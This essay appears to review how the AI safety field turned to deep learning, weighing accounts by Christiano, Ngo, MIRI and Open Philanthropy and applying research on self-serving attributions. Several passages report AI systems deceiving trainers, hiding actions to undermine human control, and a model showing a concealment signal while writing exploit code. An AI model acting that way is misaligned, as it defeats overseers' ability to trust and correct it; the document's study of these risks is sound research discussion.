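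The 2017 experiments are the clearest example of an early result that lasted. Christiano recalls that before then, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later trained chatbots with the method, and developers still use methods derived from it.

In another project, in mid-2017, Alec Radford helped Christiano try the method on language models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, and transformers soon replaced LSTMs in this kind of work. At DeepMind in 2019, Ngo, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic worked on training characters in simulated worlds to follow written instructions. Language models later learned to follow instructions without a simulated world.

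These cases suggest that an earlier turn would have gained limited time. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began full-time work at OpenAI in 2017. A laboratory that had hired him immediately might have had the Atari result a year or two sooner. But he thought language was the most important area to study, and even the networks of mid-2017 were too weak for his prototype. At that point he hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team finished it in 2019, partly because it had to build so much software to handle large models. More engineers might have shortened that delay.

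Christiano also expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those will show the most interesting kinds of deception and reward hacking. This counts against starting very early. If he is right, experiments on the networks of 2014 would have been useful mainly for training people. That could still matter a great deal, because if a field doubles in size every three years, starting three years earlier makes it twice as large at every later date. The gain would probably have been smaller, since the field's growth also depended on money and on AI becoming impressive enough to attract students.

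A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that companies will eventually fix any fault that makes their products worse, so safety researchers who fix it first may only speed up the industry. On this view, they should have spent the early years on problems that companies could not yet see or had no reason to solve. Another commenter answered that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix, but not obvious enough for governments to stop AI development until it is fixed. Early work that makes the more serious dangers visible would then still be valuable. This seems right, but it is a stronger argument for early tests and demonstrations than for early improvements to chatbots.

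### If there was never enough time

If Bensinger is right that people could align deep networks eventually but not in the time available, an earlier turn would have changed little.

An earlier start might not have changed the outcome. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and the field began serious work on neural networks in 2016, giving it 14 years, where a 2013 start would have given it 17. The extra three years decide the outcome only if the work takes between 14 and 17 years. With either start, the field succeeds if the work takes ten years and fails if it takes 50. MIRI thinks the true situation is closer to the 50-year case.

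The example treats alignment as either finished or not, which favours MIRI. Marks hopes that each generation of AI will help people make the next one safe. Under that plan, small improvements help, such as making a model slightly less likely to sabotage safety research. An earlier turn to deep learning might have produced more of them.

Christiano accepts that most of the benefits he claims for the research are not real if RLHF and its successors cannot work, but he disputes that premise. In 2023 he wrote that almost all the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He considered it an open question whether AI would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify a probability of 90% instead of 50%. He also thought researchers might make fundamental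 improvements to RLHF.

A more recent estimate, *How hard a problem is alignment* (early 2026), falls between the two positions. It measures the task in person-years and concludes that alignment is probably easier than the Apollo programme. It also estimates that perhaps 10% to 20% of the work is done and that the rest is not on course to be finished in time. It mainly recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate. If this is roughly right, earlier recruitment would have helped, though mainly by making the field bigger now.

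### What the models of 2025 and 2026 show

Marks finds some encouragement in current models. In his 2026 comments he wrote that they are capable of causing a great deal of havoc but mostly don't, and only sometimes cause a moderate amount, mainly because they refrain from it, although safeguards help. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks whose results are hard to check. He thinks all of this could have gone much worse, and that building AI from language models is probably a large part of why it didn't.

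Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought the field had mostly been lucky. This is a fair objection to using current models as evidence for the safety research of 2017. People who cared only about making AI more capable might also have chosen language models, and the models would still have learned from human writing.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes other researchers' work on "model organisms", in which they set up simple situations where real models misbehave, so that they can measure how easily this happens and which remedies help. Nobody could have done this with the systems of 2014. The article also gives the argument that such trial and error should keep working, because new models are very expensive and improve on old ones gradually, so none is likely to gain a decisive advantage suddenly.

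Christiano has become more alarmed. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" and wrote that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Training AI agents to maximise reward could give them reasons to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these were personal judgments and did not come from a model.

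The researcher who made the best case for early experiments now thinks the danger is urgent. This brings him closer to MIRI's view, particularly since he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without much better alignment. But 15% is far from near-certain failure, and he still thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk.

Some evidence also bears on MIRI's complaint that nobody can read a neural network. A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed to Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, one of its recent models. Researchers there had found that an internal signal associated with concealment or deception was active while the model wrote a line of code that set off an exploit. Another commenter offered to bet $90 against $10 that people looking back in 30 years will agree that no technique of this era came close to tracking deception reliably.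 Both comments are reasonable, since a method can catch some deception and miss most of it.

None of this refutes MIRI's prediction, which is about systems powerful enough to take control, and current models are not. Ngo made a related criticism of Marks's plan, writing that developers have no good measure of how close they are to a takeover, so the plan can appear to be working until it fails. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that safety work on neural networks achieves nothing. It is much less informative about whether three more years of that work would have been enough.

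### Ngo's case against the turn itself

Ngo doubts that it would have been better for the field to do the same things sooner. In the second post of *What just happened?*, published by late August 2026, he argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance "capabilities", meaning what AI can do whether or not it is safe. The field's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He thinks that in practice people used loose arguments about consequences to count almost anything as alignment research, and that colleagues were too afraid of criticising powerful people to object. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

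He is confident that people who tend to defeat their own goals should not have great power, but he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because that would mean judging too many events that never happened. He includes himself in the criticism, and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Ngo's first example is human feedback. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI on work too difficult for people to judge directly. According to Ngo, their engineering work soon had little to do with these proposals. They applied RLHF to better and better language models, in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done very little of this work differently. *InstructGPT,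 and the arrival of RLHF*, a commentary from the time, gives his view some support. It recommended the InstructGPT paper even to readers interested only in capabilities, because the model performed as well as one about 100 times its size.

Ngo's account of GPT-3 is mostly about Amodei, who led the effort to train it on 10,000 processors. One of Amodei's arguments was that alignment researchers needed stronger models. Ngo quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei tells her in 2019 that he wants a model good enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving told another author, Sebastian Mallaby, that his team had struggled to make language models obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Ngo blames him for not publicly opposing OpenAI's strategy, because outsiders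 took his presence there and his good record as a forecaster as evidence that the strategy was sound.

ChatGPT was developed from WebGPT, a system that used a web browser to answer questions. John Schulman was working on WebGPT by 2021, and Ngo remembers him presenting it partly as alignment research, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, its question-and-answer format and its training on human feedback, but left out the unreliable browsing. In the comments, a researcher who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously weak. If that memory is accurate, at least one person recognised the mistake at the time.

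Ngo finds the same pattern at the other companies. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. In its first paper, Anthropic presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment, which meant building the assistant first. Many of these researchers reasoned that somebody else would do the work if they didn't, but Ngo points out that this person would most likely have been another alignment researcher using the same excuse.

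### Learning to think like machine-learning researchers

Ngo had made a separate complaint about ideas six months earlier. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) compared the concepts that machine learning and alignment use to describe AI. Machine-learning researchers assumed that an AI's goals came from a reward function, so the idea of giving it an instruction in English hardly made sense to them. They had similar trouble with "situational awareness", a system's understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. Large language models later made both ideas ordinary.

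Ngo thinks alignment researchers wasted time translating their concepts for this audience and sometimes confused themselves. One result was the term "goal misgeneralization", which suggests that a system has drawn the wrong lesson from its training. He thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has defined the right lesson. He now thinks much less of his own paper explaining alignment in deep-learning terms. He recalls that he, Open Philanthropy and other groups pushed hard for engagement with machine learning's concepts, and calls this "a significant mistake". A reply to his first post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, quotes him making much the same criticism there, that the field had given up clarity about AGI for conformity.

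This argument is compatible with studying neural networks. Ngo praises Chris Olah's early attempts to understand what happens inside them, and he is excited about agent foundations partly as a way to align them. A group could have turned to deep learning in 2013 and kept its own concepts. Ngo also concedes that machine-learning researchers made alignment researchers more precise, and he is unsure about one case in which the translation seems to have led to good experiments. Isolation may protect good ideas from premature criticism, but it can also protect bad ideas. MIRI kept more distance from mainstream machine learning than most groups did and still made slow progress.

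### How much difference did the work make?

In his defence, Christiano argues that RLHF mattered less than his critics think. He wrote in 2023 that imitation works nearly as well, that developers can fix many obvious faults in cruder ways, and that others would have adopted RLHF anyway as models improved. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

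Oliver Habryka objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference between two successive versions of GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He expected that people would otherwise have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

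Ngo finds this suspect because OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Christiano did not discuss that result in his essay. However, the OpenAI sentence Ngo quotes mentions only GPT-3, and Ngo added the detail that this GPT-3 had already been trained on human-written examples. If OpenAI was comparing InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, the result shows that some kind of further training was very valuable, but not that RLHF was much better than imitating good conversations, which is the claim Christiano disputed. Beth Barnes, another researcher, also suggested that the model had probably been fitted to the preferences of the particular people who judged it. Ngo later admitted that this might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

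Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person, while Ngo is criticising a whole community. If 20 safety researchers had each brought powerful AI four days closer, together they would have brought it nearly three months closer. Christiano would answer that other people would have replaced them. He thought Schulman's team would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. But Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he is not a clear example of someone outside the safety community.

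A commenter on *What just happened?* thought the industry was already growing quickly and put the whole community's effect at two to four years at most. That is far more than Christiano's estimate of his own effect, and both figures are guesses. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so one company's restraint achieved little. Ngo could reply that OpenAI's chatbot also depended on alignment researchers, and that restraint by everyone would have achieved more.

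Even a long delay might not have been good. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", a gap between what AI could already do and what people realised it could do, so progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt when they noticed. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, until nothing remains to slow it later. In the comments, one defender replied that the argument is consistent with AI arriving sooner. The benefit would be slower progress at any given level of ability, which would leave more months to study nearly dangerous systems. A critic answered that AI now seems likely to start improving itself just as investment in computer chips is growing fastest, so the timing could hardly have been worse. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's reasoning, thought the overhang arguments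 looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

Another commenter told Ngo that he couldn't show the work was a mistake without estimating how much harm it had done. The researchers he criticises already agreed that acceleration was a downside and thought the benefits outweighed it. Ngo replied that nobody can estimate this reliably, and that he was relying on how convenient and inconsistent the justifications were. That may be a good reason to distrust the researchers, but it doesn't show whether their work was worth doing.

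A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised one of OpenAI's later papers on human feedback, in which researchers trained a model to summarise text and measured how the method broke down when they pushed it too far. Ngo wrote that this moved him slightly toward thinking the work was "a reasonable bet at the time". We think that is the fairest judgment of the 2017 experiments, but it is harder to extend to WebGPT, whose connection to alignment was much weaker.

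### What each answer would have a group regret

| If this is right | MIRI should regret | Open Philanthropy should regret | Company safety teams should regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier start would have helped | Winding down its machine-learning agenda in 2017 | Waiting until 2021 to request alignment projects on deep learning | Moving to language models so slowly |
| Nobody could have aligned deep learning in time | Waiting until 2024 to make policy its main work | Relying on technical research that could not succeed | Helping to build systems that nobody could make safe |
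| The turn itself went wrong | Little about its timing | Pushing researchers toward machine learning's concepts | Counting capabilities work as alignment, and not criticising their employers |

Berger's regret that Open Philanthropy increased its technical spending too slowly makes sense only if the view in the first row is right. If MIRI is right, faster spending would mostly have funded more research that came too late. If Ngo is right, it might have trained more people to build better chatbots. Whether the 2017 OpenAI grant was a good early investment or helped a company that then sped up the race also depends on which view is right.

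The views also differ on MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its research private. By Christiano's reasoning, the secrecy deprived other researchers of a chance to learn from MIRI's engineering. Ngo admires the decision as a rare case of safety researchers giving up recognition to avoid speeding up AI.

People looking back can easily overlook this kind of restraint. A member of a research group in Prague recalled on Ngo's post that in early 2023 the group discussed letting language models write out their thoughts, and other ways to make them more capable. It published none of these ideas and went back to theory. By this account, it got almost no credit for holding back and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Marks, at Anthropic, acknowledged the same problem, saying that people tend to judge action too kindly because its effects are easier to observe than the effects of inaction.

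## How self-serving are the accounts?

Almost everyone who has written about the turn to deep learning was defending their own choices or criticising someone else's. People writing such accounts often credit successes to their own judgment and blame failures on circumstances, a bias psychologists call self-serving attribution. Open Philanthropy's leaders seem to have done this when they called its 2016 forecast prescient and blamed its slow spending partly on the difficulty of hiring, though hiring may really have been difficult. Business researchers have studied the same problem since the early 1980s in company annual reports, where executives explain each year's results to shareholders.

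### Explanations in company reports

In 1983 Bettman and Weitz compared 181 letters to shareholders from American firms in four industries. Some came from 1972, a good year for the economy, and the rest from 1974, a bad one. Firms tended to attribute good results to lasting causes under their control, and bad results to temporary outside causes beyond it. The tendency was stronger in the bad year.

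Executives might write like this to look competent, but they might also be honest. Someone who plans for success, and usually gets it, will naturally look for an outside cause when a plan fails. Bettman and Weitz tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the two years. A loss has few believable outside causes in a boom, so an honest manager should blame the economy less than in a recession, while a manager who is only protecting their pride has no such reason to blame it less. The letters' explanations of bad results fitted honest reasoning better, but their explanations of good results looked more like vanity.

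The metal-mining firms in the sample cited outside causes more than the other firms did, for both good and bad results. One would expect this if metal prices, which no single firm controls, determined much of their profit.

Also in 1983, Staw and colleagues read the 1977 letters of 49 American firms that had done extremely well and 32 that had done extremely badly. They found self-serving explanations but no significant difference between the two groups. The more a letter flattered the firm, the more the firm's share price rose in the month after publication. This suggests that executives had something to gain from flattery, though it does not prove that flattery raised the price.

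A year later, Salancik and Meindl found that executives also have reasons to accept blame. They followed 18 American firms for 18 years. Executives of firms with unstable results took more responsibility than executives of stable firms, for bad years as well as good ones. When the executives of unstable firms mentioned outside events, they also announced changes of executives. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these executives had little real control over their results and wanted to look as if they had it.

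*The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz, 2010) reviews later studies and concludes that they have not settled how much of the pattern is honest. In the paper's own sample of 49 Brazilian firms, executives took credit for 90% of good results and blamed outside causes for 83% of bad ones. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) repeated the 1983 comparison with 208 reports from Singapore. Tsang found the same general pattern, but his data strongly supported the honest explanation.

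Clapham and Schwenk (1991) studied 20 American gas and electricity companies, whose regulators could easily spot a false excuse. Executives who were deliberately managing their image should have been more careful there, but they showed the same pattern. Clapham and Schwenk suggested that managers may sincerely remember events this way. Honest and strategic excuses can also appear together. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang used a statistical model to split the blame that firms placed on outside factors into credible and strategic parts. Both were larger when firms did badly.

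### Five tests

There are too few AI safety retrospectives for statistics of this kind, and they have no profit figures to explain. But the research suggests some things to check.

- **Does the account admit something costly?** People rarely invent facts that damage them. But Salancik and Meindl's executives show that taking the blame can also be a way to look in charge. In a 2004 study of 14 American firms over 21 years, Lee and colleagues found that firms that blamed themselves for bad results had higher share prices a year later.
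- **Does it name a specific error?** Readers can check a claim that someone expected a different method to master Go. They can do much less with an admission that progress was disappointing.
- **Does it match documents from the time?** Michael Kimbrough, an accounting researcher, advised investors in an article from the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2014) to compare a firm's explanation with what was happening in the rest of its industry. For a safety group, the equivalent is to compare its account with old plans, grants and forecasts, and with what similar people believed.
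- **Whom does it blame?** An author who takes all the credit and blames only circumstances or rivals deserves more suspicion.
- **What did the author stand to gain when it appeared?** The answer might be money, recruits, votes of confidence or the satisfaction of having been right.

A self-serving account may be true, but it is only weak evidence for what it claims, because its author would probably have said much the same thing either way. Suppose a funder explains that it spent slowly because it could not hire. To use invented numbers, if funders offer this excuse 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing it should multiply a reader's odds that it is true by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a 50% probability to 60%. If a group would make an embarrassing admission 40% of the time when it is true and only 5% of the time when it is false, hearing it should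 multiply the odds by eight, which raises a 50% probability to 89%.

| Account | Costly admission? | Specific error? | Fit with documents | Who or what gets the blame | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (2020) | Yes, its main private project had largely failed | No, only three possible causes | Good, but most of the research is private | MIRI itself, or the difficulty of the subject | Trust from donors and staff |
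| Bensinger's reply | Yes, Yudkowsky had misjudged neural networks | Yes, including which methods would master Go | Good, except on how likely MIRI thought success was | Yudkowsky and MIRI | Protects MIRI's claim that deep learning is too hard to align |
| Open Philanthropy (2025) | Partly, it had spent too slowly | Partly, but it named no disappointing grants | Good on the forecast, weaker on the reasons for delay | Hiring, past grants and a young field | New donors |
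| Anthropic (2023) | Little, beyond possible bias | No | Good from 2020, unconfirmed for the mid-2010s | Nobody | Recruits, investors and public trust |
| Yudkowsky (2025) | Little in the charge itself | Yes, two reports by other people | The reports exist; the private conversations are unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy and effective altruism | Vindication, and support for MIRI's campaign |
| Ngo (2026) | Yes, his own part in the events | Yes, many | Mostly good, sometimes one-sided | Much of the field, including himself | Support for his present kind of research |

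### Admissions and their timing

MIRI's admission in December 2020 that its main private project had largely failed looks the most damaging to the organisation that made it. The admission was not part of a request for money, since MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and told donors it would make its case for funding once its plans were more solid.

Admitting failure was also safer for MIRI than it looks. MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million. Most of the income came from Open Philanthropy, whose latest grant also covered the following year, so MIRI made the admission after its largest donor had committed the money. MIRI announced staff changes along with the bad news, much as Salancik and Meindl's executives did, but this is weak evidence of image management because an organisation that drops its main project has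 to move people.

Soares allowed that MIRI might be at fault. Of his three possible causes, poor execution and a flawed theory would both reflect badly on MIRI, and only the difficulty of the subject would excuse it. His statement lacks detail, however. Bensinger was more specific when he conceded that Yudkowsky had expected other methods to succeed at Go. But AlphaGo had already refuted that forecast, and Bensinger kept the belief that MIRI's later campaign depends on, so his concession hurt MIRI's reputation somewhat without weakening its case against deep learning.

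Open Philanthropy's two statements from 2025 had different purposes. Berger expressed the regret about slow spending in his report on the previous year. He and Oehlsen recalled how bold the 2016 forecast had felt in the second essay of a three-part series, which they ended by promising a third part on why the field urgently needed more philanthropic support and how new funders could help. A prospective donor would want to know whether Open Philanthropy had judged AI well in the past.

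This gives Open Philanthropy a clear interest in the story of early foresight. The regret about pace was convenient too, because a funder that admits it spent too little is also arguing that someone should now spend more. That doesn't make either statement false. Karnofsky did make the forecast, and he complained about the lack of ready grants and staff in 2016, long before anyone needed an excuse. New donors' money would also go to AI safety work, not to Berger or Oehlsen. But neither statement mentioned the large grants to MIRI, which is suspicious because those grants are the hardest part of Open Philanthropy's record to reconcile with its forecast.

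Berger and Oehlsen also cited the contest for critics as evidence that Open Philanthropy supports people who disagree with it, since the top award went to a project that had strongly challenged its thinking. Yudkowsky argued that the same contest rewarded only comfortable disagreement, and the winners fit both descriptions.

Anthropic's account, which credits its founders with foresight, admits the least error. An account can benefit the company and still be accurate, and the scaling paper supports the later part of Anthropic's claim.

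### The critics' interests

Critics have a bias too. In 1972 Jones and Nisbett described the actor–observer effect, the tendency of people to explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's failures by character or ability. As the effect predicts, Berger explained Open Philanthropy's slowness by the shortage of staff and projects, while Yudkowsky explained its errors by the kind of organisation it was. Insiders know about obstacles that outsiders never see, but they may also fail to notice their own habits, so the effect gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

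Yudkowsky made his charge in December 2025, about three months after publishing a book that called for a halt to AI development. If Open Philanthropy had suppressed saner views, that would help explain why the world had not listened to him. But he publicly asked for evidence that he was wrong and said what would count, which someone interested only in winning would probably not do.

Ngo now does research in agent foundations, the field he portrays most favourably in his history, and he acknowledged that readers could see him as promoting his own work. He also wrote that he had been fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only about two years ago, because of the arguments he was now making. If that is accurate, he formed his opinion before he had a stake in the field, which makes it less suspect than if he had formed it after joining. His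 two years of work in the field could still bias his account.

Ngo's use of documents is more uneven. He wrote that MIRI received less than 10% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2017, and treated this as a sign that Karnofsky gave according to prestige. The percentage is correct on his figures, which were $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the money mainly for influence and a board seat, and without that grant MIRI's share was about 27%. Ngo's comparison also stopped in 2017, and by 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for more than half of MIRI's budget.

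Ngo also wrote that Dewey's main reason for not giving MIRI more in 2017 was the lack of support among AI researchers. Dewey did give this reason, but he put more weight on the lack of any case where a complete set of axioms had helped with a real AI system. Ngo's version makes Dewey look more deferential than he was. Ngo's claim about OpenAI is better supported. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI received only $133 million of the $1 billion its backers had announced, and Ngo worked out that Open Philanthropy's grant therefore made up more than a fifth of its donations. The grant would have been 3% of the announced $1 billion.

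### Did MIRI plan to build the AI itself?

Wei Dai accused Ngo of a more serious omission. Dai, an early designer of digital currency, has argued with MIRI about strategy since 2004. Ngo had criticised Karnofsky for being misled about AI for eight years because he trusted prestigious opinion. Dai replied that for a similar period MIRI had planned to have a small team, perhaps with a single philosopher, build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence with humane goals that would repeatedly improve itself. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding this plan.

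The charge bears on MIRI's explanation of its timing. A group that plans to build the first advanced AI itself can choose its own method and largely ignore those of other developers, which a group that only advises them cannot do. If the charge is true, MIRI's early indifference to neural networks came partly from its own plans, as well as from its interest in agents of every kind.

The evidence that MIRI planned to build Friendly AI itself is strong for the years up to about 2013. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as designing a Friendly AI and then building it. He summed up MIRI's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI and later joined Open Philanthropy, wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or something equivalent to it, creating Friendly AI.

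Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would not need to build a smarter-than-human AI itself. Earlier that year, he and Yudkowsky had agreed on compromise wording for MIRI's bylaws. It listed research, raising awareness and advising others, and added that MIRI would build such an AI, with humane goals, "as necessary". The compromise confirms that the plan to build one was real and that MIRI's leaders disagreed about it.

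Ngo asked for a source showing that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and Dai's evidence for that was much weaker. He pointed to the plan from about 2013 and said he could not remember or find a clear retraction. He also recalled Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, telling him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. He thought she might have wanted him to object publicly. The claim about recruiting is second-hand and relies on Dai's memory, though Taylor was in a position to know.

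Oliver Habryka had already disputed the charge in late 2025, when Dai made it in a post of his own. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years. As he remembered it, their plan was always to make technical progress on alignment, build a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He objected especially to Dai's original wording, that MIRI had planned to build an AI "to take over the world". Dai changed the wording to a "world-altering" AI after talking to Habryka and Taylor.

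Taylor's own recollection lies between the two. At MIRI she heard people discuss "pivotal acts", single actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, such as melting the world's graphics processors. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told it had to be much bigger. She thought MIRI believed such an act would require AGI. But she did not claim to know that MIRI meant to carry it out itself, and she said MIRI's secrecy made its role hard to judge.

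Habryka also conceded that, after rereading the old arguments, he was more convinced that some people had wanted to go ahead and build the AI. He admitted that he understood MIRI's four or five years of confidential research much less well, and thought the idea might have had more influence during those years. Dai accepted that by 2016 MIRI was moving from an AI that would govern the long-term future to a limited one that would perform a pivotal act.

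Dai is therefore right that the plan existed and that Ngo's history would have been fairer if it had mentioned the plan. His claim about the money is doubtful. In 2016 MIRI told donors that Open Philanthropy's grant would support its two theoretical agendas, and half its team was planning to work on machine learning. A larger grant might eventually have helped MIRI build something, but nobody has produced a 2016 document that describes using the money that way.

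They also disagreed about whether the omission was important. Ngo thought MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and MIRI never completed that step and so never built anything dangerous. Dai was more worried about what would have happened if MIRI had nearly succeeded, because a small team working fast and in secret could easily have missed its own mistakes. He compared this with cryptography, where experts have published security proofs and other people have found a false assumption years later. He thinks the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short.

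Dai and Ngo also have an interest in how this history is told. Dai opposed the plan from the start, so he would look right if it was foolish, and he described his post as relitigating old debates. Ngo was holding up the early community as a model of clear thinking. MIRI, which now campaigns to halt AI, has been fairly candid about another, more awkward part of its early history. Its 2024 strategy update says that it began in 2000 by trying to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral.

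### Did Open Philanthropy's forecasts suit its friends?

Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy's forecasts were wrong, and that they were self-serving because they suited its funders and friends. The second charge is plausible, because a funder whose median forecast was around 2050 and who put the risk of catastrophe around 5% could take AI seriously without alarming respectable people. It could also support OpenAI, where Karnofsky's housemates worked. A funder that expected ruin within 15 years would have found both much harder.

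One way to test the charge is to compare Cotra's date with other forecasts, as Kimbrough compares a firm with its industry. If comfort had pushed Cotra's date back, it should be later than the dates of people without those ties. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 gave dates of about 2060, and in Hadshar's comparison, using the superforecasters' numbers moved Cotra's median to about 2090. These groups defined advanced AI differently, but Cotra's 2050 does not look unusually late beside their dates.

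It does look late beside the eight FHI staff, whose middle estimate in 2017 was 2034, and beside what MacAskill remembers of Open Philanthropy's own advisers. So whether it looks late depends on whose estimates it is compared with. Yudkowsky could say that the right comparison is with the people who had thought hardest about AI. An outsider could reply that those people also had a reason to want an early date, because it made their work seem urgent.

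It is also hard to tell which forecast would have served the friends' interests. Amodei was already arguing for scaling by about 2018, so if Cotra had just adopted the opinions of Karnofsky's circle, her date would probably have been earlier. Forecasts of rapid progress also benefit AI companies by attracting investors and recruits. If Open Philanthropy had predicted AGI by 2030, a critic could have accused it of advertising for OpenAI. The charge of self-interest fits an early forecast as well as a late one, so it doesn't explain either.

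The charge of self-interest fits the low estimate of risk better, since people who build AI have a more obvious interest in a low estimate. But Carlsmith and Cotra had both moved to more worrying numbers before ChatGPT was released. If pressure from funders or friends had determined the original numbers, that pressure must have weakened by then. Without records from the time, the charge remains a guess about motives. Early drafts of the two reports, with reviewers' comments, would show whether anyone had asked for more reassuring numbers. Correspondence with Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, might show whether they had a view.

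The evidence is firmer for the related charge that Open Philanthropy deferred too much to respectable opinion. In his 2016 account of changing his mind, Karnofsky wrote that he had once treated MIRI's "lack of impressive endorsements" as the most important fact about it. The admission is specific and against his own interest, but it concerns how he judged MIRI before he began funding work on AI risk. It does not show how Cotra or Carlsmith arrived at their numbers years later.

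### Memories and missing records

Critics also misremember. In 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Yudkowsky had told him on Facebook, around 2017, that deep learning would not lead to AGI and that symbolic AI, the older kind based on hand-written rules, would. The user cited this in arguing that alignment researchers should start over. Another user agreed, adding that people gave Yudkowsky too much credit for his predictions.

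In January 2026 the first user found some of the old Facebook comments and realised that he had misremembered important details of his exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger. He crossed out the story but left it visible, and told readers to treat it as unreliable. The original version also conflicts with Bensinger's account, in which Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from methods that were neither neural networks nor hand-written rules. Someone who remembers that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks may assume that he favoured the best-known alternative, hand-written rules.

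The user had no obvious reason to invent the story, and he corrected it even though doing so weakened his own argument. Honest people can therefore give false accounts of this period. The error was discovered only because Facebook had kept the comments. Many of the recollections on both sides concern private conversations that left no such record, including what Open Philanthropy's staff told Yudkowsky and what Taylor told Dai. Ngo, who relied heavily on his own memories, said he had not shown his history to most of the people in it before publishing, and he invited corrections.

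Some groups have reviewed their past without publishing the results. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that grew out of MIRI, held a weekend to discuss what had gone wrong with its work, and one attendee could not recall anyone writing it up. A critic who was not invited argued that outsiders should give no credit for reflection they cannot see. The attendee thought that was fair, but replied that the better test of MIRI was whether it now opposed the AI companies effectively, whatever it had published about its reasons. Outsiders can use that test to judge MIRI's present campaign, but not to learn why MIRI made its earlier choices.
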